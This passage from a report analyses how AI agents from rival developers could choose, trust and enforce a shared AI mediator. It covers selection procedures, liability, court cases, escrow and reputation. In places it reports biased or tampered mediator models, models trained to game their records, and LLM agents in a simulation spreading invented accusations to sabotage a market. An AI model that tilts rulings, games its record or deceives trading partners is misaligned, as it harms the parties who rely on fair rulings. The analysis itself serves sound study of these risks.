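| Exactly opposed | 27 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Opposed only on the top two | 9 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| Opposed on the top three, with a shared second choice | 12 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Same pattern as the buyer and seller above | 21 | 17 | 19 | 10 |

Shortlisting did better than veto and ranking in every row, though the difference in the third was not statistically significant. The effect of practice depended on the rankings. When the rankings were exactly opposed, students who met the pattern early in the session failed 21% of the time with shortlisting and 41% with veto and ranking. Those who met it late failed 13% and 11% of the time, so shortlisting no longer did better. With the fourth pattern, shortlisting's advantage grew. Students failed 16% of the time with shortlisting and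 19% with veto and ranking early in the session, and 6% and 24% late.

Shortlisting was weak in the third row because some students chose out of spite. The student naming the shortlist could selfishly list their own favourite and two options that both students disliked, leaving out the compromise that both ranked second. When this happened, 19% of the students who had to pick chose one of the disliked options, even though this left them worse off too. Perhaps expecting this, 42% of those who named the shortlist included the compromise. An AI agent might not retaliate this way, but people, not agents, will probably make a choice that governs thousands of disputes.

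The procedure matters less when the rivals rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, because good play then leads to the middle candidate under any of these procedures. De Clippel and colleagues examined 750 cases in New Jersey in which an employer and a union each vetoed three of seven arbitrators. The vetoes overlapped in 87% of cases, so the two sides weren't completely opposed. They don't seem to have agreed much either, since random vetoes would overlap in 89%. With AI models, a shared wish for competence should bring the rankings closer together, while the models' known leanings push them apart.

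In *Adversarial Selection*, Cohen, Klement and colleagues (2026) propose a version of shortlisting for two rivals that want a panel of models. One side divides the candidates into as many groups as the panel has seats, and the other picks one model from each group. Suppose nine models are ranked from the buyer's favourite (1) to the seller's favourite (9), and the groups must contain two, three and three models, with one left out. The buyer's best division is 1–2, 3–5 and 6–8, and the seller then picks 2, 5 and 8, its favourite in each group. The panel is the same if the seller divides and the buyer picks. Cohen and colleagues prove that, when the two sides' preferences are opposed, a panel chosen this way represents the whole list better than one chosen by a random draw or alternating vetoes.

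### Would publishing the models' records help?

To choose well, the sides need to know how each model tends to rule. An obvious step is to publish how often each one finds for buyers and for sellers. California similarly requires private arbitration companies to publish information about their consumer cases from the previous five years.

Such records can also tempt arbitrators to rule wrongly in order to look even-handed. In *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, Klement and Neeman work out when arbitrators give in to this temptation. In their model, each side can veto one of three arbitrators. Some arbitrators always favour the same side, while others care about being right and about earning another fee.

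If the fee is small, honest arbitrators rule correctly, and the records help both sides avoid biased ones. If the fee is large enough, an honest arbitrator suspected of favouring sellers will rule for the buyer in its first case, whatever the evidence. Each side deserves to win half the time in the model, so this arbitrator is right only half the time, no more often than a biased one. Ruling for the buyer does reveal that the arbitrator isn't biased, which helps whoever hires it next, but Klement and Neeman show that publishing records can still make rulings less accurate overall.

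A model earns no fees, and a fixed version can't adjust its rulings to improve its record. But its developer can adjust the next version and wants customers to choose it again. Publishing records helps when fees are low, and a large developer's mediation fees are probably tiny compared with its other income. Its reputation for fairness could still be worth much more than those fees, and a firm that sells only mediation depends on both. Either kind of company might train a model to produce an even record instead of correct rulings.

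The two sides can get better evidence about models than about people. Klement and Neeman note that information about accuracy would always help but is hardly ever available for arbitrators. Human arbitrators hear different cases, so one who finds for sellers 70% of the time may have heard cases in which the sellers had stronger claims. Every model on a list can rule on the same past cases, as in the Kleros experiment. These can include cases whose right answers both sides accept.

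The sides can also make it harder for a developer to please the side that chose its model. The law-firm site International Arbitration describes a procedure at the dispute-resolution institute CPR in which each side chooses one arbitrator, but the arbitrators don't learn which side chose them. A neutral host could likewise send cases to a model without telling its developer which side chose it.

### Choosing before or after the dispute

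Two firms that choose a model before any dispute arises may not know which of them will need a strict standard of proof. If each expects to be the buyer half the time in cases of similar value, a 6-point bias towards buyers disadvantages neither on average, and both mainly want accurate rulings. Cohen and colleagues likewise hold that selection rules must be fixed before the sides' preferences are known.

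Choosing a model early helps less when the parties' roles never change. Lemon is always the company in its disputes, so it could tell in advance which model suited it. The Kleros team warns that a company in this position has every incentive to write that model into its contracts. Its customers are unlikely to compare models before they click "accept".

If the sides wait until a dispute arises to choose a mediator, they can first run the case through every candidate. Suppose three of the five models rule for the buyer and two for the seller. The buyer vetoes the two that favour the seller. The seller can veto only two of the other three, so the remaining model rules for the buyer. Alternate striking leads to the same result, and so does shortlisting, because any three names the seller puts forward must include at least one model that favours the buyer. The choice of mediator therefore becomes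 a majority vote of the five models, which the sides could have held directly by using a panel.

The problem is worse if only one side tests the models. Suppose only two of the five models favour the buyer, and a seller that hasn't tested them names three at random. The shortlist has a 90% chance of including at least one of the two, and a buyer that has tested them will pick it. The buyer then usually wins a case that most of the models would have decided against the buyer. The sides should therefore agree on the model, the version and the reserve before there is a case file to test the models on.

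### Who draws up the list?

Writing the list can give more influence than picking from it. Suppose five models lean towards the seller by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and both sides care only about this lean. If they play well, they will end up with the middle model, which leans 6 points towards the seller, under any of the three procedures. If the five models were instead evenly spaced from 4 points towards the buyer to 4 points towards the seller, the middle model would be neutral. But if the seller could then add two models that strongly favoured it, the middle of the seven would lean 2 points towards the seller.

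People face a similar choice in disputes over internet domain names, where the trademark owner who complains chooses which approved organisation will handle the case. Klement and Neeman cite a study by Michael Geist (2002), which found that complainants won just over 83% of cases when the organisation appointed a single arbitrator, but 60% before panels of three, where both sides had a say in the appointments. Part of this gap may arise because domain owners with a strong defence have more reason to ask for a panel.

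Giving both sides a veto may not fix a list in which every candidate might favour sellers. The buyer vetoes the candidate most likely to favour sellers, but the seller vetoes the one most likely to be fair. Klement and Neeman find that when most candidates are probably biased, a random draw is more accurate than a choice by vetoes.

The sides could each nominate two models and let an outsider nominate a fifth. Each side would probably nominate models that favour it and strike the other's two, leaving the outsider's model. The sides would still have to agree on the outsider, which may be easier than agreeing on a model. *Compromising on Compromising Rules* (Barberà and Coelho, 2022) proposes three forms of shortlisting in which the sides also settle who names the shortlist and how long it is. These procedures are robust to candidates added for strategic reasons.

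An arbitration body could also supply the mediator. According to Sinclair, in *AI & Dispute Resolution*, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced in November 2025 that their AI arbitrator was available for construction disputes. The sides then wouldn't have to choose a model, but they should still ask whose model the mediator runs on and who approves its updates.

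The Kleros team prefers approved lists, with a duty to disclose which model and version decided each case and a right to challenge a model with a known leaning. It leaves open who should maintain such a list. The maintainer should test and list each version separately, because a side that accepts Opus 4.7 might have good reason to veto Opus 4.8.

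## Who answers when the mediator is wrong or biased?

Even a carefully chosen mediator will get some cases wrong. Suppose a seller's agent has to deliver a customer list by midnight New York time on a Friday in July. The server log, which uses universal time, shows delivery at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday. New York is four hours behind universal time in July, so the list arrived half an hour late. The mediator instead subtracts five hours, the winter difference, so it finds that the list was on time and awards the seller the $800 in dispute.

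The buyer wants someone to explain the ruling, correct it and compensate for the loss. The buyer can easily prove the mistake, but can't tell from one case whether the mediator would have checked more carefully if the mistake had hurt its own developer's side.

### Who might have to pay?

If the mediator was an outside supplier's closed model, the supplier probably has the logs needed to explain the ruling, but it is unlikely to pay much compensation. Suppliers' business terms commonly limit their liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year, so a firm that spent $50 on mediation might recover at most $50.

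The developer of an open-weight model usually owes nothing for a wrong ruling. The MIT and Apache licences, which cover many such models, offer the software without any warranty and exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. The host may have promised only to run the model faithfully. If the buyer reruns the case and gets the same wrong ruling, that shows that the host kept its promise, so nobody has to cover the loss. The sides could pay the host to accept the risk. If 2% of rulings in $800 disputes were wrong and the host refunded each loss in full, this would cost about $16 a case.

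Under rotation, the responsible developer is easy to identify, but the user may have no contract with it. If OpenAI's model makes a mistake during its turn as mediator, a Claude user might be able to complain only through Anthropic. Anthropic may not bother over $800, especially if complaining about OpenAI's rulings invites complaints about its own. The rotation agreement should therefore let users complain directly.

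Responsibility is hardest to assign when the mediator is a panel of models. Courts usually ask whether a loss would have happened without the defendant's act. If five models vote unanimously for the seller, changing any one vote would leave the result the same, so each supplier can say that its model made no difference. Courts make exceptions when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the loss on its own, but no single vote was enough here.

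A panel may also have no coherent explanation for its ruling. Suppose the contract gives the buyer a refund only if the list was late and the delay caused a loss.

| Model | Was the list late? | Did the delay cause a loss? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Two of the three models find that the list was late, and two find that the delay caused a loss, but the panel refuses the refund by two votes to one because only one model finds both. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Each model can give reasons for its vote, but the majority's findings contradict the panel's ruling. The sides can avoid this by having the panel vote on each question separately, and they can make its organiser responsible for the result. If the organiser hides which models voted, as GenLayer does, the buyer can't tell which supplier to ask for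 an explanation.

An auditor that certified the mediator is responsible only for its tests. A model whose bias is well below the agreed limit can still make a mistake in a ruling, such as misreading a time zone. To hold the auditor liable, the buyer would have to show that it skipped or mishandled a test, and might also need a contract with it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditor owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the company's audited accounts to buy shares.

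It is even harder to get compensation for bias than for a plain mistake, because each user loses only a little. A five-point tilt costs the disfavoured side an average of $40 in a close $800 dispute. Over 10,000 such disputes that comes to $400,000, but no single user has much reason to sue. The developers could agree beforehand that if a later test finds a tilt above the limit, the mediator's developer will compensate everyone on the disfavoured side.

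### Can a court undo the ruling?

Courts can annul an arbitrator's award, but seldom because it is wrong. The leading case on AI is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The contract gave the provider 90 days to dispute a refusal to pay, but its association waited nearly three years. The arbitrator dismissed the claim, citing a nonexistent scholarly article and several nonexistent earlier decisions.

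A Canadian court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated his authority to AI. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI, and an award with a few minor false references might still be upheld.

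The court rejected the care provider's other argument, that the 90-day limit broke Quebec law, because judges may not review the merits of an award. Under the precedents it followed, even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" decision stands. The buyer with the late customer list would probably fail for the same reason. Annulment also only restarts a case, so the care provider got a new arbitrator, who could dismiss its claim again.

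It is unclear how this reasoning applies when both sides knowingly choose a model. The Quebec arbitrator delegated a task that the parties had entrusted to him personally, whereas two firms that name a model in their contract get the decision-maker they asked for. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court also worried that AI may be unable to exercise discretion and may reproduce hidden biases. Those worries remain even when both sides agree to the model.

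French law is stricter, since only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator. A model's ruling might still bind two firms as a term of their contract, but they probably couldn't enforce it in France as an arbitral award.

In an earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer who lost an arbitration asked a federal court to vacate the award, alleging that it contained facts from outside the record and that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award over the winter holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the allegations were true or would have mattered.

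### Does an arbitrator's immunity cover software?

A party can rarely sue a human arbitrator over a bad decision. American courts give arbitrators much the same immunity as judges, and extend it to organisations that administer arbitrations. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators and their employees and agents unless they act in bad faith. Without immunity, every loser could try to reopen its case by suing the arbitrator, and arbitrators would be tempted to favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue.

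Nobody can sue a model, because it isn't a legal person. No court seems to have decided whether immunity protects the company that built or runs the model. A neutral host has a reasonable claim to immunity, because if losers could sue it over every ruling, it might start to favour the customers most likely to sue.

The claim to immunity is weaker for a developer. Immunity protects a person's independent judgement in a particular case, whereas a developer, like a manufacturer, makes one product for thousands of cases and can test it beforehand. If the developer also made one of the party models, it may gain when the mediator errs in that side's favour. Protecting such a developer would remove one of its main reasons to look for bias.

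The sides could instead call the ruling an expert determination, in which an outside expert settles a question under their contract. This may avoid rules about who can be an arbitrator, but it can give up arbitrators' immunity from being sued. In *Arenson v Casson Beckman* (1975), Britain's highest court held that an accountant who valued shares for two parties could be liable for negligence. A contract can restore some of the protection, at least against claims by those who signed it.

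### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) requires a human arbitrator to review the awards its AI drafts. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must agree to AI-led arbitration. They submit their arguments and evidence in writing, then check the AI's summaries of them. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it before signing. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the AAA's list, though either side can object.

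*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the AI's errors. That responsibility is mostly professional, since under the rules the losing side can't sue the arbitrator or the AAA, or call either to testify. The rules don't mention the liability of the company whose model writes the drafts.

After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the service had handled the late customer list, the buyer would have called the wrong time difference a calculation error, and the seller would have called it a finding of fact.

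A careful reviewer should catch that mistake before signing, but bias is much harder to spot. Two models can reach opposite but defensible rulings, as in the Kleros cases, and the reviewer sees only one draft.

The two sides never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed. Showing them the draft after the award would help, as would publishing how often arbitrators reverse the AI's proposed result.

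Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the service had not produced an award by March 2026, so there is little experience to judge it by. Filing a claim costs $2,500, so the service would make no sense for an $800 dispute.

### What the EU will require

Annex III, point 8 of the European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court. According to the Act's preamble, these uses are high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties. A binding ruling has such effects, but a suggestion that either side can reject arguably doesn't.

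Duties for providers of high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. Providers will then have to manage risks, document and test their systems, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Oversight will be difficult for a mediator that rules within seconds and without a person present.

The Act helps fill the gap left by open-weight licences. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system, so a host that sets up an open-weight model as a mediator would take on these duties itself, whatever the developer's licence says.

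But the Act wouldn't get the buyer its $800 back, because it relies on regulators and fines. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, and wouldn't compensate a firm for losing a dispute.

### What a record has to contain

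Without the invented citations, the Quebec care provider might never have discovered that the arbitrator used AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when a ruling contains no such obvious signs. A good record removes the guesswork. It should contain:

- the exact model, version and settings, and the name of whoever ran it
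- the full prompt, including any instructions from the host
- the evidence, with a digital fingerprint of each file
- each model's vote and reasons, and any changes a person made
- where, by when and on what grounds a side can appeal

In the customer-list case, the evidence would show the time in the server log, and the mediator's reasons should show it subtracting five hours. A model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its verdict, so the buyer should also rerun the case several times with the correct New York time in the file. If the ruling consistently changes, the mistake decided the case.

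The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) helps to run, covers an earlier part of the record, the terms the sides agreed to. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the protocol attaches a fingerprint of those terms to the payment and that each side keeps a copy of them. Either side can later prove which terms applied. If the terms named a particular version of a model as mediator, the seller couldn't claim afterwards that the sides had agreed on another.

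The Legal Context Protocol requires a service to publish only one file with one mandatory field, according to *The Standard*. The fields for a dispute method, jurisdiction and arbitration clause are in *Level 4*, which is advisory. The protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable or record how a mediator reached its decision.

Two internet drafts go further. An internet draft is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months.

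*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft that expired in April 2026, proposes that each award include the findings, the reasoning and every panel member's signature. Each entry in the case log contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change to any entry would be detectable. The draft also recommends a public list of mediators with their bias audits. The sample entry for a GPT-4 mediator has scores for bias related to gender, organisation size and the amount claimed, but none for bias towards GPT agents.

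*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sends disputes worth up to $1,000 to panels of AI models and larger ones to people. Only the agents' principals, the people or firms behind them, can be parties. An agent can flag a problem, but its principal, or someone the principal has authorised, must file the dispute. This keeps responsibility with someone who can pay and be taken to court, and it stops agents from filing thousands of claims unnoticed.

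Stone's ruling format requires the verdict and a fingerprint of the reasons. It has room for only one arbitrator's identity and signature, even when a panel decided, so a split vote would be hidden unless the panel mentioned it in the reasons. Anyone can check that an authorised arbitrator signed the ruling, but that check wouldn't reveal an error such as a wrong time zone.

### Appealing to someone who won't repeat the mistake

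Stone's draft allows one appeal, to a panel of five. For the $800 dispute, the original filing fee would be $80 and the appeal fee $120, and a winner gets its fee back. Counting only the appeal fee, the buyer gains on average by appealing if it has more than about a 13% chance of recovering the $800. But the buyer has only 12 hours to file after an AI panel's ruling, and its agent can't file for it, so a small firm could miss the deadline overnight.

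The new panel comes from a different part of the arbitrator list, but the draft doesn't require it to use different models. Stone does recommend mixing model providers on the list and monitoring for arbitrators whose rulings are suspiciously alike. But Kohli found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a second panel might also subtract five hours.

A person is a better choice for the appeal, and the cost needn't be prohibitive. The buyer could be required to identify the step it disputes and the evidence against it, so the reviewer doesn't need to reread the whole case. Here the reviewer would only have to check New York's time difference in July.

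## What keeps each side from leaving or ignoring the shared mediator?

A correct ruling does the winner little good if the loser ignores it. Whether a shared mediator lasts depends on what each side can gain by defecting from it, and on how soon the other side would notice. There are four ways to defect:

- A side can refuse to use the mediator and act for itself.
- It can use the mediator, lose, and ignore the ruling.
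- It can take the dispute to a friendlier mediator.
- A developer that supplies the mediator can alter it or withdraw access to it.

Once an agent has delegated its move to a mediator, it can't ignore the mediator, because the mediator makes the move. A ruling is easier to defy, because the loser usually has to make the payment itself and can refuse.

Mediation can fail altogether if each side can take a dispute to a different mediator. Suppose a buyer and a seller dispute 100 credits, and the seller expects 50 from the shared mediator but 58 from a second one that favours sellers. The seller files with the second mediator, and the buyer files with one that favours buyers. If each obeys only the ruling it likes, they effectively have no mediator, and each expects 40. A contract that names one mediator helps, but it works much better if a third party holds the disputed money and pays out only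 on that mediator's instruction.

### When is it worth obeying a ruling?

Suppose a side has just lost and can save *g* credits by ignoring the ruling. The other side then refuses to mediate with it again, so it loses a benefit of *v* credits in every later dispute. As in the rotation example, a credit in the next dispute is worth *d* credits now, and *d* is lower if another dispute is unlikely or far off. The later benefits are worth

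*vd* + *vd*² + *vd*³ + … = *vd* / (1 − *d*).

The side obeys if this is at least *g*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *v*).

In the dispute over 100 credits, an even-handed mediator gives each side 50 on average instead of 40, so *v* is 10. If ignoring a ruling would save a side 30 credits (*g*), *d* must be at least 30/40 = 0.75. If the mediator tilts against that side by 5 credits, *v* falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 30/35, or about 0.86. The last column below gives *g*/*v*, the number of future disputes, counted at full value, that would make up for the 30 credits.

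| Tilt | Benefit per future dispute | Lowest *d* at which the side obeys | Future disputes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in the side's favour | 15 | 0.67 | 2 |
| None | 10 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 against the side | 5 | 0.86 | 6 |
| 8 against the side | 2 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 10 against the side | 0 | Never obeys | – |

Bias therefore leads the disfavored side to disobey the mediator at a much smaller tilt than would make it refuse the mediator outright. In the earlier example, each side could tolerate a tilt of up to 10, but only because both were sure to obey. If obeying is voluntary and *d* is 0.8, a side needs a benefit of at least 7.5 per dispute, so it can tolerate a tilt of only 2.5.

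The threat behind this condition may not be fully believable, because the side that refuses to mediate also loses 10 credits per dispute. It may relent after a while, and if the other side expects that, it has less to lose by ignoring a ruling.

The user and the developer also weigh the future differently. A small firm that rarely meets the same opponent twice may have a *d* far below 0.75. Its developer has thousands of customers who benefit from the mediator, so it could require them to obey rulings and close the accounts of those that don't, though it might not do this to its largest customer.

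### Do agents use a mediator they are free to refuse?

The best experimental evidence on refusal comes from CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues had agents from rival developers play against each other. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they counted as two models, one with reasoning and one without. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

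The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits all of them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

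In the mediation experiments, each agent first proposed a mediator. A proposal stated only which move the mediator would make for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent chose whether to delegate to that mediator or play for itself.

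Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with other ways of encouraging cooperation. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent history shown | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their past partners' history as well | 0.23 | – |
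| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract for payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more. The six models start with equal shares, and the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. The cooperative models die out without any arrangement, but when there is a mediator, the models that use it well take over and cooperation becomes complete.

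Before selection, most of the shortfall under mediation came from the two weakest models. Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one choice was best but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". Some proposed mediators were also poorly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, it was an equilibrium for everyone to delegate under 80% to 89% of the proposals, and the rate was lower in the other two games.

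The mediators in CoopEval were fixed rules, not language models. Each made the same move for everyone who delegated, which left little room to favour one developer's agent, and the agents could read the whole rule beforehand. CoopEval is therefore good evidence that capable agents from rival developers will use a mediator they can check. It didn't test whether they would trust a rival's model as the mediator, or obey a ruling they disliked.

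### A marketplace with cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) tested mediation in a setting closer to trade. In its simulation, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one good but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could also cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, the researchers added agents that always cheated, and by round 151 there were 16 of them.

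Agents could delegate a trade to the mediator for free. If both did, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Honest agents each earned a total of 1,556 points on average with this mediator, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other. Agents delegated 58% of trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest and suggest that the option of mediation deterred it.

Punishing cheats afterwards helped a little when an automatic regulator did it, but did harm when the agents did it themselves. Honest agents earned 1,288 points with a regulator that fined and suspended frequent cheats. They earned only 685 when agents could pay to punish others, because each left the expense to somebody else, and 852 when agents could file complaints. A complaint cost 1 point to file and brought 3 points in compensation if it succeeded, but cost a further 2 if it failed. A victim therefore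 needed at least a 60% chance of winning to avoid losing points on average. A successful complaint left the victim only 2 points better off, while one unit of a needed good was worth 3. Agents would likewise have little reason to take complaints to a mediator whose fees are high compared with its awards.

Contracts also fell below the baseline, at 1,130, although they had done best in CoopEval. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and many didn't bother. This suggests a mediator should be easy to use, whoever supplies it.

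Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to wreck the market. The most effective attack cut honest agents' earnings by 13%. The attackers sent traders private messages that cited real trades and invented bad motives for them that nobody could disprove. A side that wants to leave a mediator could similarly cite real rulings and call them favouritism.

The rankings are less certain than they look because the researchers ran each condition only once. Their first, crude attack raised honest agents' earnings by 217 points, more than mediation's 204-point lead over the second-best arrangement. They think the attackers accidentally made trading easier, but the increase could also be chance. All the honest agents also ran on the same model, and the mediator was again a fixed rule.

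### Holding the money in escrow

With escrow, the losing side can't keep the disputed money by ignoring a ruling, because it never holds that money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a version for agents that uses a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. The hiring agent pays into the program, the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the money.

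*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) has a third party run the checking program. The client can't withhold payment for finished work, and the provider can't collect it without finishing. The two sides must write their agreement in formal terms and agree on who runs the program.

Escrow that releases payment on a mathematical proof suits a computation with a checkable answer, but nobody can write such a proof that a customer list is "clean and current". ERC-8183, a proposed escrow standard for the Ethereum blockchain, leaves such questions to an evaluator, who decides whether to release the payment or refund it. The evaluator acts as a mediator, so escrow can enforce its rulings but can't make them fairer.

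Escrow makes a biased mediator more dangerous, because a side that can't withhold payment after an unfair ruling can protect itself only by refusing to sign the next contract. Escrow also covers only what is in the account, so if the dispute is over customer data that the buyer has already copied, returning the payment doesn't get the data back.

### Deposits

Unlike escrow, a deposit can cover more than one dispute. Each side leaves money with a neutral holder and loses it if it ignores a ruling, which lowers the gain from disobeying. With a *d* of 0.75 and a tilt of 5 against it, a side will obey only if disobeying gains it no more than 15 credits. If ignoring the ruling would save it 30 credits, a deposit of 15 is just enough. With an even-handed mediator, the same side would need no deposit.

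The neutral holder can easily see whether a side has paid, so a deposit against ignored rulings takes little judgement to administer. A deposit against bad work is harder because someone has to decide whether the work was bad.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how large a deposit must be to deter theft. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 credits for its clients and earns a fee of 50. It could steal 500 and start again under a new name at a cost of 50, keeping 450. If it must first leave a deposit of 408 credits, and tying up that money costs 2% of it, or about 8 credits, then stealing earns 500 − 408 − 50 = 42 credits and honesty earns 50 − 8 = 42. A slightly larger deposit makes honesty the better choice even if the agent ignores future earnings. If honesty also brings in future business, a smaller deposit is enough.

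The 8 credits are a cost to honest agents, and the burden will be heavier for a small firm that borrows at high interest than for a large one. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time instead of money and leaves the detailed design to later work. AI developers have plenty of computing time, but a developer's credit for time on its own machines is poor security against that developer, so the neutral holder would need time on somebody else's machines.

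### Reputation

A public record of who ignored rulings costs much less than a deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats a good reputation as an asset that brings an agent more work, and suggests limiting the transaction size of agents with a poor one. It also says audits need to distinguish an agent that failed from one that followed malicious instructions. If a user told its agent not to pay, the refusal should go on the user's record.

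Reputation won't keep a side from leaving or ignoring the mediator if that side can discard a bad record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation depends on persistent identity, since agents can otherwise return under a new one. This is a serious problem with anonymous agents, but less of one with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI can't escape their records by changing their names, so they could vouch for their users and accept a mark on their own records when a user ignores a ruling.

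A good record can also make cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues point out that a trusted agent has more future business to lose, but clients also entrust it with more money that it could steal. They prove that under some conditions the second effect outweighs the first, so the temptation grows with reputation. An agent that has obeyed a hundred rulings over small sums may still disobey one over a very large sum.

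In CoopEval, reputation was much less effective than mediation at getting models to cooperate. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and showing them more history slightly reduced cooperation, so agents may fail to reward a good record even when they can see it.

Finally, a record of disobedience hurts the party that disobeyed only if others think the ruling was fair. If a Claude user ignores a GPT mediator's ruling, other Claude users may well sympathise.

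### When the supplier pulls out

TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI said it had used the model to benchmark its own progress. If OpenAI relied on a Claude mediator under ordinary terms, Anthropic could cut off its access again, so the two companies would need a separate contract guaranteeing OpenAI's access.

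A year later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, which also makes the rival Grok models. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), which quotes Reuters. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) gives the cutoff date as November 12, which left Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. In December, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had reversed the decision in a new deal with SpaceX. Even if a supplier later drops its threat to withdraw, the threat can unsettle a mediator's users, because they can't tell whether the mediator will still be available to hear their cases.

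A supplier may also have to withdraw a mediator because of a government order. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. If either model had been mediating disputes, its pending cases would have stopped, even those between two American firms.

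The agreed reserve model can take over new cases, and the contract can require the supplier to finish pending ones where the law allows. The sides also need to prevent a developer from withdrawing the mediator just to avoid a ruling it expects to go against it. For example, they can let the reserve model decide any case that the withdrawal interrupts.

### How stable is each option?

Whoever supplies the mediator, each side notices at once if the other refuses to mediate or doesn't pay what a ruling requires. The options differ mainly in how easily someone can tamper with or exploit the mediator, and how long that can go unnoticed. The case counts in the table use the same standard as the earlier 55% example and assume the rulings are the only evidence available.

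| Option | Easiest way to defect quietly | When the other side would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside closed model | The supplier alters it to please a large customer | After about 780 cases for a 5-point tilt |
| Open-weight model on a neutral host | A side rehearses arguments on its own copy, or gets the host to alter the model | Perhaps never for rehearsal, and after reruns of one case for an altered model |
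| Rotation | A developer tilts its model for its own turns, or a side times disputes to the rota | After about 1,560 cases for a 5-point tilt, since the model decides only half |
| Panel with both party models | A developer makes its own model more partisan | After about 3,100 cases for a 5-point leaning, or 780 if the panel publishes each vote |
| Jointly audited model | The developer that runs it substitutes another version | On the first ruling with reliable proof of which model ran, otherwise after hundreds of cases |

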